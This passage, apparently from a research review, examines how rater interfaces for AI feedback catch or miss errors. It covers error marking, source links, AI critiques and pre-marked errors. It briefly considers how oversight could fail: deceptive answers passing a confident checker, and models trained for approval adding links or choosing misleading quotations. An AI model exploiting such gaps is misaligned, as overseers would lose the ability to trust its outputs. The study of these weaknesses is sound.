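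*STORIUM* (2020), a project on computer-generated stories, showed crowd workers the preceding story along with each continuation they rated. It paid them $0.50 per rating, assuming each would take two minutes, but completion times suggested that most workers had not read the preceding story. This fits the cost-benefit account, which predicts that showing raters the context will do little when reading it takes effort and brings no extra pay.

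### Marking errors before scoring

Full MQM requires expensive specialists, so Kocmi and colleagues designed a lighter format. In Error Span Annotation, raters highlight each error and mark it major or minor, without choosing a category, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. The marks stay visible while raters decide on the score, which should tie the score more closely to the translation's actual errors. Raters cannot highlight missing words, so the format has a separate tag for omissions. Without that tag, a translation that dropped a sentence could end up with no marks.

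The researchers tested the format on English-German output from 12 systems and one human translator. They hired 28 raters in three groups, two for the new format and one for full MQM, and used WMT's earlier expert annotations as the standard. Both formats ranked about 95% of system pairs in the same order as the standard, and scoring without marked errors did worse.

That is good news for anyone who wants to rank translation systems cheaply. For catching errors, the results are less reassuring:

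| Raters | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|
| WMT's earlier experts, full MQM | 3.37 |
| New group, full MQM | 0.53 |
| New group, lighter format, first run | 0.45 |
| New group, lighter format, second run | 1.00 |

The new MQM group marked less than a sixth as many errors as the earlier experts, under nominally the same scheme. The two groups using the lighter format had identical screens, but one marked more than twice as many errors as the other. Kocmi and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to differences between the groups of raters. Some of the experts' extra marks may be quibbles, but most probably aren't.

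A group of raters that misses most errors can still rank systems correctly, as long as it misses them at similar rates for every system. A developer therefore can't infer much from a high match on rankings about the catch rate on any one output. Popov and colleagues report that in the English-Russian data, the marks from WMT's own campaign covered only 12.3% of the errors that their experts found, and 26.6% of the serious ones. The format can't explain all of this gap, because campaign raters also spent much less time on each passage, about 68 seconds in 2025 compared with the experts' median of 14 minutes.

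### One overall score or a list of questions

Most people who rate chatbots give a single score or preference rather than marking error spans. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what such a score leaves out. One group of crowd workers scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. Another group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error in the same outputs, including factual errors, repetition and refusal to answer.

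The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less, though they are often the most harmful errors and take the most work to check. For example, a rater notices a refusal immediately but has to look up a date to find out that it is wrong.

Asking about factual errors directly does not mean that raters find them. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers looked for errors again, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves:

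| Style of the output | Crowd workers who marked a factual error | Researchers who marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in assertive outputs, where the crowd found the fewest. The table gives only overall rates, and the two groups may have objected to different outputs, so dividing one column by the other does not give an exact catch rate. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the gap for assertive outputs is so wide that the crowd must have missed most of the errors in them.

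The instructions told workers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. That left little time to look things up, so they may have relied on a confident tone instead of checking. The outputs came from 2023 models, and newer models make different mistakes, but raters who can't check a claim still have to judge it by how it sounds.

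A list of questions can also cause false alarms. The researchers sometimes showed workers an output written for a different prompt. Workers rightly called these outputs irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Apparently, their general impression influenced their answers to the separate questions. The error list also influenced overall scores, which tracked the listed errors more closely among people who had gone through it.

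*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changed how the answers look but kept the question the same. The tool uses GPT-4 to split two long answers into short claims, each with one piece of information. It connects similar claims in the two answers with lines and fades claims that seem less relevant to the prompt. The full text of both answers stays on the screen.

In a test with 160 online participants, each person made five comparisons with the tool and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. With the tool, they chose the better answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% without it, and took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain rose from 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out participants who were fully certain of their choices.

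The gain amounts to about one extra correct choice for every four people. A choice counted as correct if it matched the preference an earlier rater had recorded in a public dataset, whether or not either answer was true. The dataset's creators agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. The researchers also removed questions that called for professional knowledge, so the test provides little evidence about specialist errors. The tool probably helps people keep track of two long answers, but the fading could make an error in an aside harder to see. Shi and colleagues say the design is unsuited to judging tone or coherence.

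### A human-written text for comparison

Raters can also compare a model's text with one written by a person. In 2021, Karpinska and colleagues asked crowd workers and English teachers to rate stories by people and by GPT-2, an early language model. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) recounts that crowd workers who rated the two kinds separately showed no preference for the human stories, while the teachers clearly preferred them even without a direct comparison. Karpinska and colleagues reported that crowd workers' judgments improved when a human-written text appeared beside the machine's, and attributed this to better calibration.

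In the 2023 paper, three other teachers rated human and machine stories in random order, which gave them some basis for comparing the two. They too preferred the human stories, though less clearly on grammar. Teachers seem to have their own standard already, but crowd workers may need to see a human text for comparison. GPT-2's stories were weak, however, and seeing a human text beside a current model's output might help raters much less. Some human texts are also poor. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters who saw no error list scored the human-written references above two of the four models and below the other two, and raters who saw the list put the references last.

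### Whether raters notice a swapped preference

Some interfaces prompt raters to explain their choice, partly as a check on quality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer, presented as the participant's choice, with a prompt to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

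Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). When the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star", one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That case is memorable but not typical. Wu used AI models to sort the written explanations, with some checking by hand:

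| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

About a third of the explanations fit the original choice. Many of the participants who gave them may therefore have remembered what they liked without studying the new page. Others may have noticed something odd and said nothing. Counting answers to a later questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

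The swaps were also easy to miss. The page did not show the other answer or a label such as A or B, and some pairs may have been worded similarly, since they had to differ in at least about a tenth of the text. Participants' own choices matched the dataset's labels just 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many had no strong preference.

The experiment shows that a written explanation is weak evidence that the recorded preference is the one the rater meant. It does not show that people choose at random or overlook errors while comparing. If a software fault reversed some of the labels, raters would catch few of them on a confirmation page like this one. Keeping both answers on the page, with the chosen one marked, would mean raters don't have to rely on memory. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both visible.

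### Errors that both outputs share

Showing a rater a second answer exposes an error only where the two answers disagree. If both give the same wrong year for a treaty, the rater sees no discrepancy and may take the agreement as confirmation.

Song and colleagues measured high consistency, but their figure covers only errors that the rater marked in at least one of the translations. It excludes any shared error that the rater missed in both, so it does not show that such misses are rare.

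A form that asks only for a preference loses shared errors even when the rater sees them, and training can't recover them, because standard RLHF looks only at the gap in value between the two answers. If the answers would be worth *a* and *b* without the error, and the error costs each of them *e*, it cancels out:

(*a* − *e*) − (*b* − *e*) = *a* − *b*

If both answers contain the same error, a separate question about each would give raters a place to report it, but they would still have to notice it. Two answers from the same model are especially likely to share a mistake because both draw on the same training. Pairing an answer with one from a different model or a human writer is better, at least when the aim is to catch errors.

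## Experiments on source links and retrieved evidence

Source links can help raters catch a mistake that two answers share, because raters can check whether the source supports a claim instead of judging whether it sounds right. Two early question-answering systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), supported their answers with quotations from web pages, which raters could see when judging the answers. AI search tools now routinely add links.

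### Rating support separately from truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-step procedure for rating whether a sentence is attributable to a source. A sentence is attributable if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to the source," followed by the sentence. Raters first see the sentence and any conversation before it, with the source hidden, and decide whether they can understand the sentence. If they can, the source appears and they judge whether it supports the sentence.

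In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, and the system says "he was 25 years old". The rater has to work out that this means Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Hiding the source at this stage stops raters from using it to fill gaps in an unclear sentence and then marking the sentence as supported.

Even with the right passage on the screen, the second step can take some thought. The Wikipedia paragraph in the example gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date but not his age. Another example claims that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the source gives each film's running time. The rater has to add three numbers, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that the claim refers to the theatrical editions.

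The procedure measures whether a source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures, so a sentence that accurately repeats a hoax from its source counts as attributable.

### Passages or explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared source passages with an AI's account of the same passages. Eighty online participants each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were false. One group saw only the claim. Three others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, a short ChatGPT explanation based on those paragraphs, or both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

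| On the screen | Accuracy, all claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People were almost equally accurate overall with passages and with ChatGPT's explanations, and explanations took them less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not clearly fix this, although participants spent long enough to read them. The figures are rough, since each group had only 16 people and the model was from 2023.

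### Ten displays for the same fact-checking task

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested more displays with material closer to real rating work. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority verdict was the gold label.

The researchers also built an AI checker. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. A program confirmed that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The researchers ran the checker 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

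The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while unassisted online raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. The main experiment therefore focuses on these 280 sentences, where human judgment can add the most.

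Each of the ten conditions had a separate group of about 72 raters. All raters could search the web themselves, so the displays saved them the work of finding evidence but did not give them access to anything new.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
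| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
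| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the display with search results and quotations clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 67.3% without assistance to 73.3%. It helped when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when the checker was wrong. (A chart caption gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the results split by whether the checker was right fit 67.3%.)

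Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right. However, overall accuracy with that display was 69.8%, which implies that raters were right only about 45% of the time when the checker was wrong, worse than chance. Raters who saw only the quotations had to draw their own conclusion, and the checker's mistakes in reasoning could not mislead them directly.

The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. It is the best result of nine comparisons with the same baseline, so luck may have inflated it. Quotations clearly beat only two of the other displays, the opposing cases and the verdict with confidence. Jain and colleagues also report accuracy, which combines faulty sentences caught with good sentences passed, so it doesn't show whether quotations raised the catch rate or lowered the false alarm rate. Splitting the results by checker accuracy doesn't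 settle this, because the checker can be wrong either by rejecting a true sentence or by accepting a false one.

All the displays made raters slower. Search results without selected quotations took the most time, probably because raters had to sift through them, and these results had no clear benefit. Raters also took much longer with quotations than without assistance. Under the cost-benefit account, checks should take less effort, but easier checks can still add time if raters who would otherwise have guessed decide to make them.

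A bonus for accuracy had less effect than in the maze experiments. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences the checker got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not clearly change. The checker's reasoning and verdict still misled raters who were offered the bonus, and quotations no longer gave these raters a clear advantage (72.4% against 68.9%).

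### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 uncertain sentences it was 74.1%, slightly above what less practiced raters had achieved with quotations.

Quotations now made no clear difference, and the fullest display lowered accuracy on those sentences to 70.0%. Perhaps practiced raters had become good enough at finding evidence that the checker's selection no longer added much. A developer who tests a display on new raters can't assume it will still help them once they have experience.

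### Sending uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues also tested a rule for dividing the work. It accepts the checker's verdict when confidence is above 62% and otherwise uses the majority verdict of human raters. People then judge 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. The gain over using the checker alone is:

share sent to people × (human accuracy − checker accuracy on those items)

In an extra round, raters with quotations reached 84.5% accuracy on these sentences by majority vote. The gain is therefore 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the paper reports an overall accuracy of 91.3%. The rule reached 89.3% with the unassisted raters from the first round.

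Rater experience, rather than the quotations, may explain most of the difference between 91.3% and 89.3%. The extra round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones, while the unassisted ratings came from the start of the project. When practiced raters worked with and without quotations in the same round, the overall results were 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. Both are still better than the checker alone, so the evidence supports sending uncertain items to people more strongly than it supports this particular display. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the results, which probably makes the rule look slightly better than it is.

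Under this rule, people also never see the sentences that the checker misjudges with high confidence. If the checker confidently rated a deceptive answer as correct, the answer would pass without any human looking at it.

### Trust in links that nobody opens

Jain and colleagues showed their raters the quotations. Many tools show only a link or a number, which is useful as evidence only if someone opens it, though an unopened link can still make an answer look more credible.

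Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI-written search answers on nine topics, including vaccines, immigration and gun control. Adding reference links raised trust by about as much when the links were invented or broken as when they were valid. The effect was statistically clear on only three of the nine topics. The experiment measured trust rather than missed errors, since an answer with a bad link can still be true.

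In Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. But when people hovered over a random citation, which revealed its web address, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. That comparison is small, but it suggests that a very quick check can remove the trust that random citations add.

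Raters can't trust an unopened link on the assumption that someone would have noticed a fake, as an ordinary reader reasonably might, because noticing is their job. If they reward answers for having links but don't open them, training will favor answers with links whether or not the links support the claims.

### How often people open sources

Google users seem to rarely open the sources cited in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of some results pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. They counted clicks on only the first three sources cited in each summary, and about 1% of visits to pages with a summary led to such a click.

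People check more in experiments with set tasks, though checking is still uncommon. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to write a short essay with a chatbot's help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with an AI's answers, and separately watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT.

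| Setting | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking a cited source | 1% of visits |
| Own questions to a chatbot (Ding and colleagues) | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Essay with a chatbot (He and Liu) | Clicking a source | 0.3 to 0.9 clicks per person |
| Factual questions online (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking at least one source | 26% of answers |
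| Factual questions while thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking at least one source | 64% of answers |

None of these people were professional raters. A search user may just want a quick answer, while a rater whose instructions call for checking sources has a reason to open them. The high rate in the think-aloud study is consistent with this, since a researcher was observing the participants. But instructions to check don't guarantee that raters will catch errors. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to look facts up, and the workers still missed most of the errors in confident answers.

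The number of links is another obstacle. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines. About 9% had no citations, and the rest had nine on average. Even at an optimistic 15 seconds each, opening nine links takes more than two minutes, so raters will probably choose which ones to check. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found that academic peer reviewers already do this, putting more effort into verifying the citations they consider important. This is sensible, but it leaves minor claims largely unchecked.

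Layout affects whether people look at sources. In He and Liu's experiment, cards showing each source's title, website and a snippet drew about 25 hovers per person when they were always visible, and about four or five when people had to open a list or hover over a citation to see them. Some of the extra hovers were presumably the pointer passing over a card on its way elsewhere.

People clicked most often when they had to expand a list to see the sources, and least often when hovering over a citation showed a preview. A preview may satisfy people's curiosity without showing whether the source supports the claim. A better preview for raters would show the passage that is supposed to support the claim.

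He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested the same layouts with 372 people, who had to cite at least four sources in their essays. As answers included more citations, people whose source cards sat beside the matching text scored higher on critical thinking than people using the other layouts. An automated system assigned the scores, which don't measure whether people caught errors. Still, the result suggests that placing sources near the claims they support matters more when there are many sources.

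### Do links help people reject wrong answers?

The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to measuring this directly. Each participant answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The AI answered half of them incorrectly. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, or both. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were generally accurate.

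If giving a different answer from the AI counts as an objection, the results yield a catch rate and a false alarm rate. Kim and colleagues do not report d′, the measure of how well people tell good answers from faulty ones, but it follows from these two rates:

| What came with the AI's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
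| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The negative values arose because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to seem more plausible than its right ones.

Source links alone raised the catch rate and lowered the false alarm rate, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations lowered both rates, mostly by making people more willing to accept whatever the AI said. Adding links to an explanation still helped, but it raised the catch rate only from 17.2% to 23.1%.

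These gains came even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and links were available, participants who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

Among people who opened a link, 63% still ended up with the wrong answer. The effort of using a source probably explains some of this. One set of links for the Brazil question led to general population pages, where a reader still had to find the two totals and compare them. A link to the exact figures might have helped more, but the experiment did not test one.

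Some participants also judged answers partly by whether they had links. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no sources. This may be reasonable when only careful systems provide links, but a model can easily learn to add them.

### What a link exposes and what it leaves hidden

Fabricated quotations are the easiest fault to deal with, and raters may not need to look for them. Wen and colleagues' raters had the source passage but not enough time to search it for the model's quotations. A program can compare each quotation with its source before the rater sees it, as Jain and colleagues' did. Raters can then spend their time checking whether the quotation supports the claim, which is harder to automate.

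Attribution rating is designed to catch unsupported claims, such as a misreported court ruling, provided the rater finds the relevant paragraph and understands it.

Selective quotation is harder to catch, because every word on the screen can be accurate. Suppose an answer says a drug reduced pain by 30% and quotes a trial report in support. If the next sentence of the report says pain fell just as much in the placebo group, only a rater who reads beyond the quotation will find out. None of these experiments included quotations planted to mislead raters in this way.

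Jain and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When their checker reached the wrong verdict, raters who saw quotations from that run still did no worse than raters without assistance. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had trained the checker to look for evidence on both sides, and a model trained to win approval might choose its quotations differently.

People also have trouble noticing when evidence is missing. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten retrieved passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. One participant found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the passages but accepted the false claim that the band went on tour eleven times, despite ChatGPT's correct explanation that the evidence did not support it.

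A model may also have read a relevant page without citing it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands appear in AI search, cites research that distinguishes the pages a model apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the citations as a complete record. A log of the model's searches could reveal pages missing from its list of links.

A poor source quoted correctly passes the attribution test by design. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that the quotations were genuine but might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". Such a warning may only make raters more suspicious of every source, as a banner would. Asking separately whether the source is reliable would at least give raters a place to record the problem, but they often can't answer from the linked page alone. Searching for other sources takes much of the time the link was supposed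 to save.

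## Experiments on AI-written critiques and pre-marked errors

Raters spend much of their time searching for errors, and an AI can do part of that search. The interface can present the errors the AI finds as written critiques, such as "the summary leaves out the side effects", which the rater accepts or rejects. Or it can highlight suspected errors in the text, and the rater deletes or corrects the highlights and adds new ones.

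Either way, the rater has to deal with the AI's own mistakes. The AI will miss some errors, and a rater who relies on its list may stop looking for others. It will also object to passages that are fine, and the rater may go along with it. The catch rate depends on how much searching the rater still does:

catch rate = (share of errors the AI flags × share of those flags the rater keeps) + (share of errors the AI misses × share of those the rater finds)

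In a hypothetical example, a rater working alone catches 50% of errors. An AI flags 60% of them, and the rater keeps 90% of those flags. The catch rate rises to 74% if the rater still finds half of the errors the AI missed, but only to 58% if the rater mostly stops looking and finds 10% of them. With a weaker AI that flags 40% of errors, the less attentive rater catches 42%, fewer than with no help.

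### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test at OpenAI in which raters looked for faults in summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage. In a typical case, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the setting was the video game Minecraft.

Raters listed as many faults as they could, with no time limit. In half of the reviews, they also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Some of the summaries contained errors that their writers had planted to mislead. Those writers later checked whether raters had found the intended flaw and whether the raters' objections were valid.

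| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques raised the catch rate considerably and hardly changed the share of objections that were invalid. But raters made more objections overall, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this comparison had a flaw, so the experiment doesn't provide a false alarm rate for good summaries.

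Raters edited only 15.3% of the AI-written critiques they adopted. When they rated summaries written by the same model, they found something to criticize in 54% without the critiques and 78% with them. The average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The extra objections were mostly minor, and many concerned omissions, though raters also reported more serious faults.

In other tests, Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognize a poor summary but not explain what was wrong with it. So when a passage has no critique, a rater can't conclude that the model detected no problem there.

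### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried critiques on more realistic work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI told them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. It did not enforce this strictly, but the requirement made the bugs harder to find.

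The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult manuals, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They also think some people could surely have beaten the models.

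In the team condition, the reviewer's form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers often kept or deleted these and less often added their own. The team results come partly from natural bugs that an earlier rater had already caught, which makes them easier than the inserted ones:

| Reviewer | Coverage of real problems | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
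| Person editing CriticGPT's comments | Similar to CriticGPT alone | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | Similar to the team | Most |

The person helped the human-AI team mainly by removing bad comments, which is useful but does little to catch bugs the AI missed. The existing comments in a pre-filled form may also influence what a code reviewer looks for.

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. To adjust this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest score:

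score = predicted quality + length bonus × number of passages criticized

Raising the bonus favors longer critiques, which find more real problems but also invent more. The researchers say they don't know which setting would produce the best training data. That presumably depends on the raters, because a long critique does little harm if they reliably delete the invented problems.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. Reading the critique can't explain the whole gap, since CriticGPT also chose which answers to recheck. But the first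 raters had clearly missed some serious problems. In the other 76% of cases, the critique found nothing that serious, so raters had many objections to reject.

These programs were short, and models have become much better at programming since 2024, so a current critic would probably find more bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critiques led to a better model after training. Later experiments looked more closely at what people do when the AI's suggestions are wrong.

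### Translators editing existing marks

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators news translations with errors already marked. Eight worked on Chinese-English and ten on English-German, and all regularly marked errors with MQM. The existing marks came from the translator reviewing them, another translator or one of two AI systems, and the translators did not know which.

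| Source of the marks | Languages | Deleted, per 100 marks | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | Chinese-English | 11 | 8 | 81 | 30 |
| | English-German | 10 | 6 | 83 | 41 |
| Another translator | Chinese-English | 25 | 13 | 62 | 59 |
| | English-German | 21 | 12 | 67 | 55 |
| AI | Chinese-English | 29 | 23 | 48 | 174 |
| | English-German | 25 | 28 | 48 | 202 |

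The translators did not treat the AI's marks as complete, since they marked about two more errors for every one it had marked. For every 100 AI marks, they ended up with about 245 in Chinese-English and 277 in English-German, compared with about 270 when they had worked from scratch. These totals are approximate because the table averages over individual translators, but they suggest that the AI's marks didn't stop people from searching or greatly increase what they found.

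Translators also added 30 to 41 marks for every 100 of their own, so a second look reveals missed errors even without an AI.

Riley and colleagues tested whether raters would accept false error marks by planting some in one document per language pair. They placed each false mark on one or two tokens that none of three earlier raters had marked, and labeled it a major error in a random category. They mixed these with the marks of the rater who had found the most errors in that document, so that the false ones would stand out less.

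Translators left 12.8% of the artificial errors unchanged in Chinese-English and 24.8% in English-German, though the researchers had expected them to leave almost none. They deleted 82.3% and 70.8%, respectively, and changed the rest. A few translators account for much of the failure to remove these errors. The median translator kept 8.8% in Chinese-English and 13.5% in English-German, but one English-German translator kept 78.8%. A project team could find such raters with little effort by planting a few false marks.

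Riley and colleagues had no gold labels, so they used agreement between different translators to judge whether a second pass improved the marks. On one measure, which compares the characters two people highlighted, agreement rose from 0.31–0.32 between first passes to 0.36–0.37 between edited versions in Chinese-English, and from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39 in English-German. When translators started from AI marks, their results also moved closer to the edited human versions in almost every comparison. Those human versions had not started from AI marks, so the closer match is not simply due to two people copying the same suggestions.

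The paper concludes that AI marks improve ratings without taking raters more time, since editing the marks took 12% less time than working from scratch in Chinese-English and 2% less in English-German. But the translators had already marked the same translations once before they saw the AI's marks, so some of the improvement and time saved may come from that earlier pass. The benefit is less certain for raters seeing a translation for the first time. The findings may also not apply to less experienced raters or to AI systems that mark errors badly.

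### Faster marking, with few additions

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, added AI-generated error marks to Error Span Annotation, the lighter alternative to MQM. Their 21 raters were professional translators and native German speakers. The system was meant to mark too much rather than too little, on the assumption that deleting a false mark is quicker than searching a whole translation for a missed error.

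| Measure | No AI marks | AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Marks per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |

The time per error fell by more than half, but the time per passage fell by only about 10%. Most of the drop in time per error comes from spreading a similar amount of time over more marks. The AI had supplied 1.51 marks per passage, and the final count was 1.63. That is still less than half of the 3.37 that specialists using full MQM had marked in Kocmi and colleagues' comparison.

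When the AI marked nothing in a passage, the raters usually added nothing either. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI found nearly everything, but Riley and colleagues' results make that doubtful. Both studies used data from the same year's translation campaign, and both included a GPT-4-based marking system of the same family, yet Riley and colleagues' translators found 2.7 times as many errors as the AIs did. The raters in Zouhar and colleagues' faster study may have searched less. Riley and colleagues' translators were also familiar with the texts and used a more demanding format, which could also explain why they added so many marks.

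Zouhar and colleagues also suggest skipping passages where the AI finds no errors, which would save up to 24% of the budget while giving almost the same ranking of translation systems. But no person would then see the errors the AI missed in those passages.

The study tested some errors that the AI had left unmarked by inserting nonsense into translations. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended with "squirrels are never". Raters marked the damaged text 71% of the time when the AI's other marks were present and 56% of the time when there were none. Pre-marking therefore did not make raters less likely to catch errors the AI had left unmarked, at least when those errors were conspicuous. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would be a much harder test.

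However, raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the intact one in 76% of cases with AI marks, compared with 86% without them. The marks may have already lowered the intact version's score, leaving a smaller difference. Raters did become more careful after meeting one of these planted errors. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document before it and 73% in the document after.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes extra work

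In the translation studies, deleting a bad mark was easy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when objecting creates more work. The 2,784 participants, all online workers in the US, saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value, supposedly from an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, and four of the seven that counted toward the results were wrong.

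Half of the participants only had to say that a value was wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer values, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

Beck and colleagues describe the result as reduced engagement. In signal detection terms, it looks more like a higher threshold for objecting, with more misses and fewer false alarms. The extra misses are still a problem if the aim is to catch faults. The researchers suggest having a separate group make the corrections, so that objecting doesn't create extra work for raters.

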